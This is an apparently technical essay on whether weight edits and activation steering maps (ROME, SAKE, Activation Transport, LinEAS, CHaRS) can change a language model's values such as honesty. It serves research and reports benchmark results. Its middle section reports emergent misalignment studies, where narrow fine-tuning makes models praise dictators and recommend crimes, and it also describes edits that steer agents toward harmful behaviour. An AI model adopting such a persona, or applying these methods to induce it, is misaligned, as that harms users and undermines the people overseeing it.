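The algebra assumes that $a$ is already known. Finding it is fairly easy for a fact, because the subject has a name. Whenever the text mentions the Space Needle, the model computes much the same key at the last token of the name, and it computes different keys for other subjects.

No particular word marks the conversations where honesty is at stake. It is at stake when a customer asks about a laptop, when a poet wants an opinion and when a program fails a test, and these conversations may have no words in common. The edit needs a direction along which hidden states vary with how much honesty is at stake, on the same scale in all three cases. Models may have such a direction, but averaging over mentions of a word cannot find it. An edit triggered by the word "laptop" gives the model a rule about laptops, and one triggered by "honest" affects conversations about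 honesty, most of which don't test anyone's honesty.

Experiments on moral editing have so far mostly taken the key from the text. For *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote over 1,200 edits in CounterFact's format, drawn from four ethical theories. One changes what "Confessing to a mistake" demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination", and another makes cheating on an exam illustrate "creativity". They applied ROME at the last token of the phrase describing the action and measured reliability by how often the new word became the model's top prediction. An edit can succeed on this measure by attaching a new word to a phrase, so a model that calls cheating creative may be no more likely to cheat or to help someone else cheat.

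*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) is more relevant because it applies model editing to agents' ethical behaviour. It reports that edits can steer agents towards a chosen behaviour, whether benevolent or harmful, in specific scenarios. But a specific scenario can serve as a key, just as a subject's name does, so these results are little evidence that an edit would change behaviour in other scenarios.

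A threshold can make the reading vector more selective. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) adds a fixed vector $v$ scaled by $\max(0,\, w^\top h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. The edit adds nothing when the reading $w^\top h$ is below the threshold $-b$, so a model could become more honest about batteries without becoming blunter about packing lists. The adapter still has to learn from its training data what $w$ should detect.

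### What goes wrong when researchers edit facts

If someone did find a key for honesty, results from editing facts suggest what might happen next. Changing a fact should also change what follows from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, and should answer "Paris" when asked where a famous tower from the 1962 World's Fair is. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) tested ROME on a dataset of 885 edits with questions about such consequences. The table shows the percentage of tests that edited models passed.

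| Test | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New answer when the question uses another name for the subject | 52.0 | 47.7 |
| New answer to a question that goes one step beyond the edited fact | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| New answer to a question that leads to the subject through another fact | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Same answers as before to other questions about the subject | 39.4 | 29.9 |

Some of these failures may not be caused by the edits, since small models are bad at combining facts and Scialanga and colleagues found inconsistencies in the dataset. But the formula predicts much of the pattern. A question that refers to the Space Needle through the World's Fair never mentions its name, so the model may not compute the edited key at the edited layer. The last row shows the opposite problem. The key identifies only the subject, so asking who designed the Space Needle triggers the same push as asking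 where it is. CounterFact's check on similar subjects can't detect this. Edits also work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learns a new answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" needs a separate edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

Models also tend to abandon edited facts when challenged. Scialanga and colleagues made 150 edits and then used a prompt to question each new answer. Llama 2 kept the new answer in 1.3% of cases. When they instead asserted in the prompt that the old answer was right, Llama 2 kept the new one in 23.3% of cases. An honesty edit that weak would fail the test of persistence the first time a customer pressed the model for reassurance.

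Even success rates on the edited questions depend on how researchers measure them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong. Earlier evaluations had put success at about 96%, but under ordinary question-answering conditions it averaged 38.5%. ROME scored 58.5%, and one method scored 1.2%. The earlier scores were inflated because researchers had fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so that one mistake couldn't lead to another, and had cut off its reply at the length of the right answer. The cutoff hid errors that came later, as when an edited model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. Letting Llama 3 8B stop by itself, with no instructions in the prompt, lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

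Making many edits causes further damage. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that after 25 consecutive ROME edits, GPT-2 XL had lost all the earlier edits and no longer gave its old answers to unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time in each of three models, and ROME's success rate ended at 0.1% in all three.

ROME minimises the change to old outputs but doesn't eliminate it, so the leakage can add up over many edits. Suppose each edit moves some unrelated output by 1% of the change it makes to its target. A hundred edits would move that output by about 10% of the target's change if their directions were random, and by 100% if they all had the same direction. The formula also assumes that $W$ is the best fit to everything stored, which stops being true after the first edit.

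*On Scope Classification* found no such collapse in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, MEMIT did no better than ROME after 1,000 edits made one at a time, and it worked best when they made all the edits in one batch.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced MEMIT's decline. They broke each weight matrix of Llama 3 8B into rank-one pieces, its singular components, and ranked them by size. Keeping only the largest pieces, which made up 5% of the total size, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. They then made 2,000 edits in rounds of 100. Little changed for about ten rounds, but then performance fell quickly. By the end, the main directions in the matrix were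 almost at right angles to their original directions. Removing the part of each edit that changed those directions prevented most of the damage. With this fix, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83% on one benchmark after 10,000 edits.

Another remedy, AlphaEdit, confines each edit to directions that the stored keys don't use. *UniEdit* (2025) found that this made ROME-style editing much more robust. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that some leakage remains because researchers have to estimate those directions from a limited sample of keys.

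These remedies suit edits to facts, which should affect few inputs. A change in how much the model values honesty should affect many, and a method that protects all the old outputs would prevent that change. Building up honesty case by case, with one edit for laptops and another for failed tests, does not look promising either. Even if the model still worked after thousands of such edits, they would cover only the cases that somebody had thought of.

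### Replacing the key with a distribution

Scialanga and colleagues blame many of these failures on editing a single prompt. Their method, SAKE, represents a fact as a distribution of hidden states. A language model generates roughly a hundred paraphrases of the statement, and sometimes a list of its implications. They run the unedited model on each one to get the source distribution, then run it again with an instruction that makes it give the new answer to get the target distribution. They fit a Gaussian to each distribution and compute the optimal transport map between the two. They apply this map to the last layer's hidden state at the last token, but only when a prompt is close enough to the paraphrases.

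They also tried a constant shift by the difference of means, with everything else the same. This directly tests whether matching the covariance helps. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Test | GPT-2 XL, shift | GPT-2 XL, SAKE | Llama 2 7B, shift | Llama 2 7B, SAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 85.1 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 97.7 |
| Paraphrases | 35.5 | 84.9 | 40.7 | 82.0 |
| Another name for the subject | 52.7 | 54.6 | 50.2 | 53.3 |
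| One step beyond the fact | 47.9 | 50.0 | 20.8 | 44.3 |
| Through another fact | 32.1 | 33.3 | 20.6 | 27.6 |

The difference is very large for paraphrases, but for consequences it is small in GPT-2 XL and mixed in Llama. SAKE still fails between 45% and 72% of the consequence tests, depending on the model and the kind of consequence. In GPT-2 XL, the constant shift also beat ROME on all three kinds of consequence, so much of the gain there seems to come from the wider set of examples rather than the shape of the map. SAKE also succeeded much more often when a prompt cast doubt on the new answer, at least 92% of the time in both models.

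A few hundred recordings can't determine the covariance of 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so the fitted map depends partly on regularisation. The method may also suit facts better than values. A person can write down most of the consequences of the Space Needle being in Paris, and an instruction can make the model act as if it were there. Doing the same for honesty would require a model that already weighs honesty correctly when instructed to.

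### Broad misalignment from narrow training

The best evidence that a rank-one edit can change something like a value comes from training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced the same effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one LoRA adapter trained on bad advice.

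Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and also saw misalignment rise sharply on eight harmless questions. They are more sceptical about how easily it goes away. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, but the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

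A single rank-one adapter trained only on financial advice changed the model's conduct on other subjects, which seems to count against the argument from geometry. Most steering vectors and nearly all factual edits lack such broad effects.

More capacity can even weaken the effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B adapters of different ranks on the insecure code.

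| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3% misaligned answers over several runs. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn writing insecure code as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a villainous character that the model already has. With more capacity, they suggest, the model learns the narrow skill without changing that character.

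The pattern comes from one training run per rank, and smaller Qwen models trained on the same code showed no peak at rank 1. Rank-1 adapters also fitted the training data less well than rank-64 ones, so part of the difference may come from how much each adapter learned. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misalignment in about 22% of answers, so misalignment doesn't require low rank. For ordinary steering tasks, rank seems to matter little. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), adapters of rank 1 and rank 8 had average accuracies within two percentage points of each other in each of four settings.

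### Building a disposition or selecting one

Training on insecure code might build a new disposition or select one the model already had. A rank-one edit to a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix has only 10,240 adjustable numbers, and the insecure code contains nothing about dictators, so whatever the model says about dictators must draw on what it learned in pretraining. This favours selection, but it doesn't settle whether the model had already combined what it learned into a single character.

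In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the character before any harmful training. The study ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical replies under two system prompts, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the replies were the same, the difference in hidden states reflected the model's representation of the speaker. These differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code and sport, and the subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

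Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed this subspace from its hidden states during training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the material for the disposition was there beforehand. However, with the subspace removed during training, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked any bad character from forming, not just this one. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Either the trained model also expresses the disposition by other routes, or the intervention works less well at that stage.

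Other results suggest the same thing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened directions associated with sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters. Steering an aligned model along one such direction made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the opposite way brought them close to normal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's hidden states before fine-tuning predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Wang and colleagues, whose adapters often acted like constant steering vectors, suggest that training pushes hidden states towards a representation the model already uses for many purposes.

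A constant shift can also cause broad misalignment by selecting a character, and later layers then produce that character's behavior. So the counterexample doesn't depend on the rank-one edit's effect varying with the input.

Selection may be only part of the explanation, however. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to portray distinct characters. Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from the villainous direction during training on bad medical advice increased misalignment, from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model. This is hard to explain if training only strengthens one direction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one with filtered data, and all four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against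 selection, because the study concerned what models read about AI, and the filtered data would still have included many human villains.

Measuring trade-offs would distinguish the two explanations better than measuring rates of misaligned answers. Researchers could prompt the original model to play a reckless character, find the price at which it discloses that a laptop's battery is worn, and check whether the fine-tuned model has the same threshold. If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the thresholds should match. Researchers could also use only laptops to train an adapter towards a threshold that no familiar character has, say \$170, and then test it on cars and houses. If a rank-one adapter applied the same threshold there, selecting an existing character would be a poor explanation.

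The second experiment matters more for anyone who wants to change a model's values. Pretraining data describe the "reckless villain" many times, but the right balance between honesty and kindness is a narrower target, and the model may contain no character who has it. The questions in the misalignment experiments don't measure how a model weighs one value against another. Even after training with the rank-1 adapter in Drake and Eberstadt's table, about nine in ten answers were not misaligned.

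### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Researchers can also steer with the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. They subtract one weight change from the other and add a multiple of the result to the original model:

$$W + m\,(\Delta W_+ - \Delta W_-).$$

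This method applies the difference of means to weights. The subtraction cancels what the two fine-tunes have in common, such as the format of the training examples. Unlike a steering vector, the result acts differently on different inputs, and it can change many trade-offs between considerations at once. Fierro and Roger applied it to sycophancy and misalignment, and found that it often generalised further than activation steering before it damaged the model's general abilities. This is consistent with the geometry, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit's richer form, because the weight changes also come from training, while a difference-of-means vector comes only from recorded activations.

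Adding weight changes together doesn't always combine their effects. Nadaf trained four adapters, each on bad advice or code from a different subject, and summed them. The sum raised the log-probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did alone, and no more than training on a mixture of harmless data did. Training one adapter on all four subjects raised it more than the sum did. Similarly, summing an adapter for honesty and an adapter for kindness might not produce a model that is both honest and kind.

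Subtraction can also fail. Nadaf removed the part of a misaligned model's weight change that lay along the villainous subspace, but this made no useful difference because that part was only 0.3% of the whole change. In another test, Nadaf edited the weights so that they could no longer write to the subspace directly. The same small push as before brought the misalignment back, and the model's representation of the character had re-formed almost entirely inside the cleared subspace. Nadaf had found the subspace by reading hidden states, and it worked well for changing them, but the weight changes that produced the disposition lay mostly elsewhere.

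## Maps that rescale and rotate as well as shift

A constant shift leaves the covariance of a distribution unchanged, and a rank-one edit changes it by a matrix of rank at most two. Affine maps have no such limit. An affine map replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$T(h) = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is any matrix and $b$ is any vector. Besides moving the cloud of hidden states, it can stretch, shear or rotate it. When $W$ is the identity matrix $I$, the map is just a steering vector.

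### Matching means and covariances

Many affine maps would bring one cloud close to another. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, looked for the one that moves hidden states least, in mean squared distance. They began by requiring only that the moved states have the target's mean, which fixes $b = m_\nu - Wm_\mu$. The mean squared distance is then

$$\mathbb{E}|T(h)-h|^2 = |m_\nu-m_\mu|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big|(W-I)(h-m_\mu)\big|^2.$$

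The first term doesn't depend on $W$, and the second is zero when $W = I$. The smallest affine change that matches the means is therefore a shift by the difference of means.

Nora Belrose and colleagues had earlier proved that no linear classifier can tell two groups of hidden states apart better than chance if and only if the groups have the same mean. Equal means are therefore a natural requirement. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed if one group is more spread out, as the shifted source was in the earlier one-dimensional example.

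Singh and colleagues then also required the covariances to match. The smallest affine change that does this is the Gaussian optimal map from earlier, even if neither distribution is Gaussian. Like every optimal map, it only stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes and never rotates it.

Singh and colleagues tested both maps on short biographies of people in 28 professions. A classifier that predicts profession from hidden states may, for example, recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. They measured this bias as the gap between the classifier's true-positive rates for men and women, which for surgeons are the shares of male and female surgeons it labels as surgeons. They moved the hidden states for men's biographies towards those for women's and trained a classifier on the result. The table shows the root mean square of the gap across professions.

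| Model | No steering | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

In Llama 2, the shift had almost no effect, while the covariance map removed about 40% of the gap and lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.3%. In GPT-2, the shift alone achieved three quarters of the improvement. In another test, on tweets in two American dialects, the two maps did equally well at removing bias from a sentiment classifier. How much the covariance matters evidently depends on the model and the data. These tests measured a separate classifier that takes the hidden states as input, and did not measure how the language model itself behaves.

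Their last experiment did change a model's output. They applied the maps to the last hidden state of GPT-2-large at every token where that state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. For each of 10,000 prompts, they generated 25 continuations and kept the highest toxicity score. These scores averaged 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with the shift and 0.29 with the covariance map. Perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text lower probability, rose from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with the shift and 30.7 with the covariance map.

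The covariance map made the text less toxic but also less fluent, and a stronger shift might have done the same. Makarov recommends comparing a map with a shift strong enough to reach the same toxicity, which would show whether it would. Several methods that required extra training did better than either map, including one that reached a toxicity of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues fitted their maps to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied them at every token, and they suggest that this mismatch hurt the results.

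### A separate line for each coordinate

Rodríguez and colleagues found different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences, and built a method called Activation Transport to correct for the difference. It gives each coordinate of the hidden state its own map of the form $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$.

They also wrote eight earlier steering methods in this form. Six have $\omega = 1$, so they only shift activations. These include the difference of means, activation addition and a method that uses a direction found by a classifier. Of the other two, one replaces some activations with a fixed value and one shrinks them without adding anything.

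To fit a map, Rodríguez and colleagues run the model on a few hundred sentences of each kind and average each coordinate over the tokens of a sentence. They sort the source values and the target values and pair them by rank, which is the optimal coupling in one dimension. Then they fit a straight line to the pairs by least squares. If $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ are the sorted source and target values after subtracting their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, the result is

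$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\,\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a.$$

An earlier version of the paper by Rodríguez and colleagues has the squares of the target values in the denominator. This is a misprint, because minimising the squared error puts the squares of the source values there, as in the published version. Using the misprinted formula could shrink a distribution that should widen.

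In the poem example, doubling the weight on honesty changes the sorted scores from −2, −1, 0 and 1 to 0, 0, 4 and 4. The correct formula gives a slope of $8/5 = 1.6$, while the misprinted one gives $8/16 = 0.5$. The fitted map is $T(z) = 1.6z + 2.8$, and the table compares it with the best constant shift, which adds 2.5.

| Honesty at stake, $a$ | Kindness at stake, $k$ | Original score | Intended score | After the shift | After the fitted map |
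|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The fitted map produces a distribution of scores closer to the target than the shift does, with a squared Wasserstein distance of 0.8 compared with 1.25. But its individual scores are less accurate, with a mean squared error of 7.2 compared with 5.25 for the shift, and the case with the most honesty at stake still gets the kind reply. Rescaling the score strengthens whichever preference the model already had.

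As before, this problem disappears if the hidden state holds $a$ and $k$ in separate coordinates, because the fit then gives a slope of 2 for $a$ and 1 for $k$. So whether the fit gives the right map depends on what the coordinates represent.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit Activation Transport's maps one layer at a time, running the model with each map in place before fitting the next. In all six of their comparisons, this gave lower toxicity than fitting all the layers at once, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

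A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how far each coordinate moves:

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the method moves each coordinate all the way to the value given by the fitted line. When used to remove something, such as toxicity, it leaves a coordinate unchanged if its value lies outside the range of the source examples, because the fitted line is only a guess there. Without this limit, the model became worse at predicting ordinary text.

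Rodríguez and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical version that only shifts, which isolates the effect of rescaling. The table shows percentages. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and the score is the share of questions on which the model ranks a true answer highest.

| Test | No steering | Shift only | Shift and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
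| Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B | 21.05 | 25.07 | 26.00 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B | 25.46 | 32.88 | 33.22 |

Rescaling made no real difference to toxicity. It helped a little with TruthfulQA, but the shift alone gave at least four fifths of the improvement in both models. Although the spreads differ, correcting them had little effect on these behaviours, perhaps because later layers do not respond much to the spreads or because fitting one line per coordinate is too crude to correct what matters.

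Rescaling made the right strength easier to predict. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about seven topics, such as football and clouds, the full method worked best at a strength of about 1, where a judge found the topic in a median of 87% of sentences. The shift alone worked best at about 2.5, which a user would have to find by trial and error. The full method also worked on image generators. In one, it raised the share of images in a requested style, such as watercolour, from about 12% to 95% at full strength.

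### Training all the layers together

Fitting each layer separately ignores how its map affects later layers. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduce LinEAS, which keeps the same coordinatewise maps but trains them all at once. The work appeared at NeurIPS under the title *LinEAS* (2025).

For toxicity, they run non-toxic sentences through the untouched model and toxic ones through the model with the maps in place. In every coordinate of every chosen layer, they sort the two sets of values, pair them by rank and average the squared gaps. Adding these up gives a single loss,

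$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} W_2^2\big(\text{steered source}_{\ell j},\ \text{target}_{\ell j}\big),$$

where $\ell$ runs over layers and $j$ over coordinates. Backpropagation then adjusts every $\omega$ and $\beta$ while the model's own weights stay frozen, and the process repeats for 1,000 steps. A map in an early layer can now take account of the changes it causes later on.

The method needs very little data. The main experiment used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations with that much data and with 1,024 sentences of each kind.

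| Model | No steering | Activation Transport, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | Activation Transport, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.52 |

With 32 sentences, LinEAS was clearly better in Gemma, somewhat better in the two Qwen models and about equal in DeepSeek. With 1,024, its lead almost disappeared. Results were similar on a harder set of prompts, where LinEAS with the larger sample was well ahead in Gemma and slightly behind in the other three models. Training everything together seems to help most when data are scarce.

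LinEAS was also less sensitive to where in the network the maps went. When the maps acted on the outputs of DeepSeek's normalisation layers, Activation Transport raised toxicity from 4.30% to 5.62%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. But LinEAS took 564 seconds to fit, compared with 16 for Activation Transport.

These comparisons don't include a shift-only version of LinEAS, so they can't show how much of its success comes from rescaling. One result suggests that rescaling may be unnecessary. In Gemma with 1,024 sentences, shifting activations in a classifier's direction cut toxic continuations to 0.30%, well below the rate for either kind of affine map. The model lost only about one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. That shift was less effective in the other three models.

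LinEAS has a clearer advantage in combining edits, which had been hard with steering vectors. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps for five topics, including elephants and fishing, and applied them two at a time. With Activation Transport, only 1.3% of the sentences contained both topics. With LinEAS, 19% did, slightly more than the 17% from asking for both topics in the prompt. This version of LinEAS had a penalty that favors leaving most coordinates unchanged ($\omega = 1$ and $\beta = 0$), so two edits may have interfered less. Without the penalty, 16% of the sentences contained both topics, so most of the improvement came from the joint training.

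Unlike shifts, affine maps can give different results when applied in a different order. Doubling 1 and then adding 3 gives 5, while adding 3 first and then doubling gives 8. Applying an honesty map and then a kindness map could produce a different model than applying them in reverse.

### Choosing which examples count

The methods so far give every example equal weight, even though some toxic sentences express toxicity much more clearly than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives more weight to the examples that matter most to the concept. It estimates how much a little extra training on each example would raise the probability of completions that express the concept relative to completions that don't. The estimate accounts for the curvature of the model's loss, which favours examples that would affect the concept without disturbing the model's other predictions.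 An example's weight can be large at one layer and small at another.

They added these weights to both Activation Transport and LinEAS. The table shows MMLU accuracy and the percentage of outputs that a judge model classified as toxic.

| Method | Toxic, Gemma 2 2B | MMLU, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic, Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.4 | 55.0 | 26.8 | 56.2 |
| Activation Transport | 8.3 | 52.4 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
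| Activation Transport, weighted | 3.1 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 9.5 | 52.0 | 10.1 | 55.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 55.4 |

Weighting made LinEAS much better at reducing toxicity without lowering accuracy. It also helped Activation Transport reduce toxicity, but lowered Llama's MMLU score to near 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model damaged this badly can produce fewer toxic sentences without becoming more polite. On two other sets of prompts, weighting helped LinEAS much less. In Gemma, for example, judged toxicity on the harder set fell only from 8.3% to 7.3%.

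Neither way of fitting the maps is better for every purpose. In the unweighted rows, the two methods did about equally well in Gemma, and LinEAS did much better in Llama. On TruthfulQA, Activation Transport did better. With 32 pairs of examples, it raised Gemma's score from 20.9% to 24.5%, while LinEAS raised it only to 21.2%.

Weighting changes the distributions that the maps are fitted to, but not the maps' simple form. Weighting mattered far more in LinEAS than rescaling did for toxicity in Activation Transport. Choosing better examples may help more than using a more flexible map.

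### Correlations and interactions

These experiments all concern toxicity, bias, truthfulness, topics or style. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring a value, but a model gives up nothing by choosing the true answer, so a higher score doesn't show that the model weighs honesty more heavily against anything else. None of the studies measured an exchange rate before and after applying an affine map.

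A map that treats each coordinate separately also can't correct how coordinates vary together, which limits its use for changing values. In the earlier example where a model's honesty switched from health to sales, the coordinates for subject and honesty each keep the same distribution, and only the correlation between them changes. Activation Transport would therefore fit a slope of 1 and a shift of 0 to both coordinates, leaving the model unchanged. The LinEAS loss in those coordinates would be zero before any training.

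A full matrix can represent correlations. If the two subjects are far enough apart, the optimal map in this example is the faithful one, and an affine map can implement it. But, as with SAKE, a few hundred sentences can't determine a full matrix for 4,096-dimensional hidden states, which has almost 17 million entries, compared with 8,192 numbers for a scale and a shift in every coordinate. Singh and colleagues reduced Llama 2's hidden states to 768 dimensions before fitting their map to the biographies. Rodríguez and colleagues mapped each coordinate separately, partly because optimal maps are hard to estimate in many dimensions, and left joint distributions to future work.

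Even a perfectly estimated matrix applies the same rule in every situation. Suppose we want to double the weight on honesty in sales chats but leave it unchanged in condolence letters. If $s$ is 1 in a sales chat and 0 in a letter, the score should rise by $s \times a$.

| Situation | $s$ | $a$ | Required change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, no honesty at stake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter, honesty at stake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
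| Sales, no honesty at stake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales, honesty at stake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a linear read-out, an affine map of $s$ and $a$ can change the score only by $c_0 + c_1 s + c_2 a$. The first row requires $c_0 = 0$, the second then requires $c_2 = 0$, and the third requires $c_1 = 0$. The change in the last row must therefore also be zero. An affine map could succeed only if the hidden state already held the product $s \times a$, or if later layers computed it.

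*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) extends LinEAS by letting the strength of the map depend on the input. When the training loss only rewarded matching the target distribution, the learned strength was close to 1 for every input, which is effectively ordinary LinEAS. The method therefore also needs examples that should stay as they are, and a penalty for changing their activations.

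## Maps that depend on the input

An affine map uses one formula for every hidden state, so it can't raise the weight on honesty in sales chats without also changing it in condolence letters, unless the model already combines honesty with the type of text. A more flexible map could move hidden states differently in different regions. Researchers have built such maps mainly by splitting hidden states into clusters and giving each cluster its own shift, or by computing a direction at every point and following it, often in several small steps.

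### A shift for each cluster

Abdullaev and colleagues model the two clouds as mixtures of Gaussians in a method called CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering). The optimal map between two mixtures has no simple formula, so they consider only couplings that match clusters with clusters. They also assume that matched clusters have the same shape, so a shift is enough to move one onto the other.

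The algorithm first splits the source and target hidden states separately into $K$ clusters each, with centres $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for the source and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for the target. Let $p_i$ be the share of source points in cluster $i$ and $q_j$ the share of target points in cluster $j$.

CHaRS then pairs the clusters. It looks for the coupling, with mass $\pi_{ij}$ going from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$, that minimises

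$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,|s_i-t_j|^2+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij}.$$

The first sum is the usual transport cost. The second is smaller when the mass is more spread out, and $\varepsilon$ sets its weight. When $\varepsilon$ is small, each cluster goes to one or two nearby target clusters, and when it is very large, each cluster is spread over all the target clusters in proportion to their sizes. The second sum also makes the problem quick to solve with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until they have the right totals.

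Next, CHaRS averages the destinations of each source cluster. The cluster's displacement is

$$D_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\,t_j-s_i.$$

While the model generates text, each hidden state $h$ moves by a mixture of these displacements:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i.$$

The weights $w_i(h)$ add up to 1. They are larger for clusters whose centres are near $h$ and for clusters that contain more points. With $K=1$, the method adds the difference of means.

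CHaRS can handle the earlier example in which a model's honesty switches from health to sales. With sales at 0 and health at 10 on the subject axis, the source clusters are at $(0,-1)$ and $(10,1)$, and the target clusters are at $(0,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. No constant shift helps here, but a sharp pairing matches sales with sales and health with health. The resulting displacements, $(0,2)$ for sales and $(0,-2)$ for health, make the faithful change. Four clusters could similarly represent the change that no affine map could make, in which the score must rise only in sales chats where honesty is at stake.

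CHaRS moves nearby states by about the same amount, so to double the weight on honesty, it would need clusters that sort conversations by how much honesty matters in them.

### The evidence for clusters

To show that a concept can occupy several regions, Abdullaev and colleagues clustered the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of harmful instructions. People could sensibly label each of the ten clusters, for example as deception and misinformation, or as theft and fraud.

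However, k-means returns as many clusters as one asks for, even from a single round cloud of points. The labels show that nearby hidden states come from similar instructions, but the states might still form one cloud with no gaps. Some clusters also seem to follow the wording of the instructions. The listed examples for theft and fraud all begin with "Outline", and those for misinformation all begin with "Write a".

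In their toxicity experiment, they applied the maps at every layer, fitting each one after the previous ones were in place. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic, for 1,000 prompts.

| Model | No steering | Activation Transport | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
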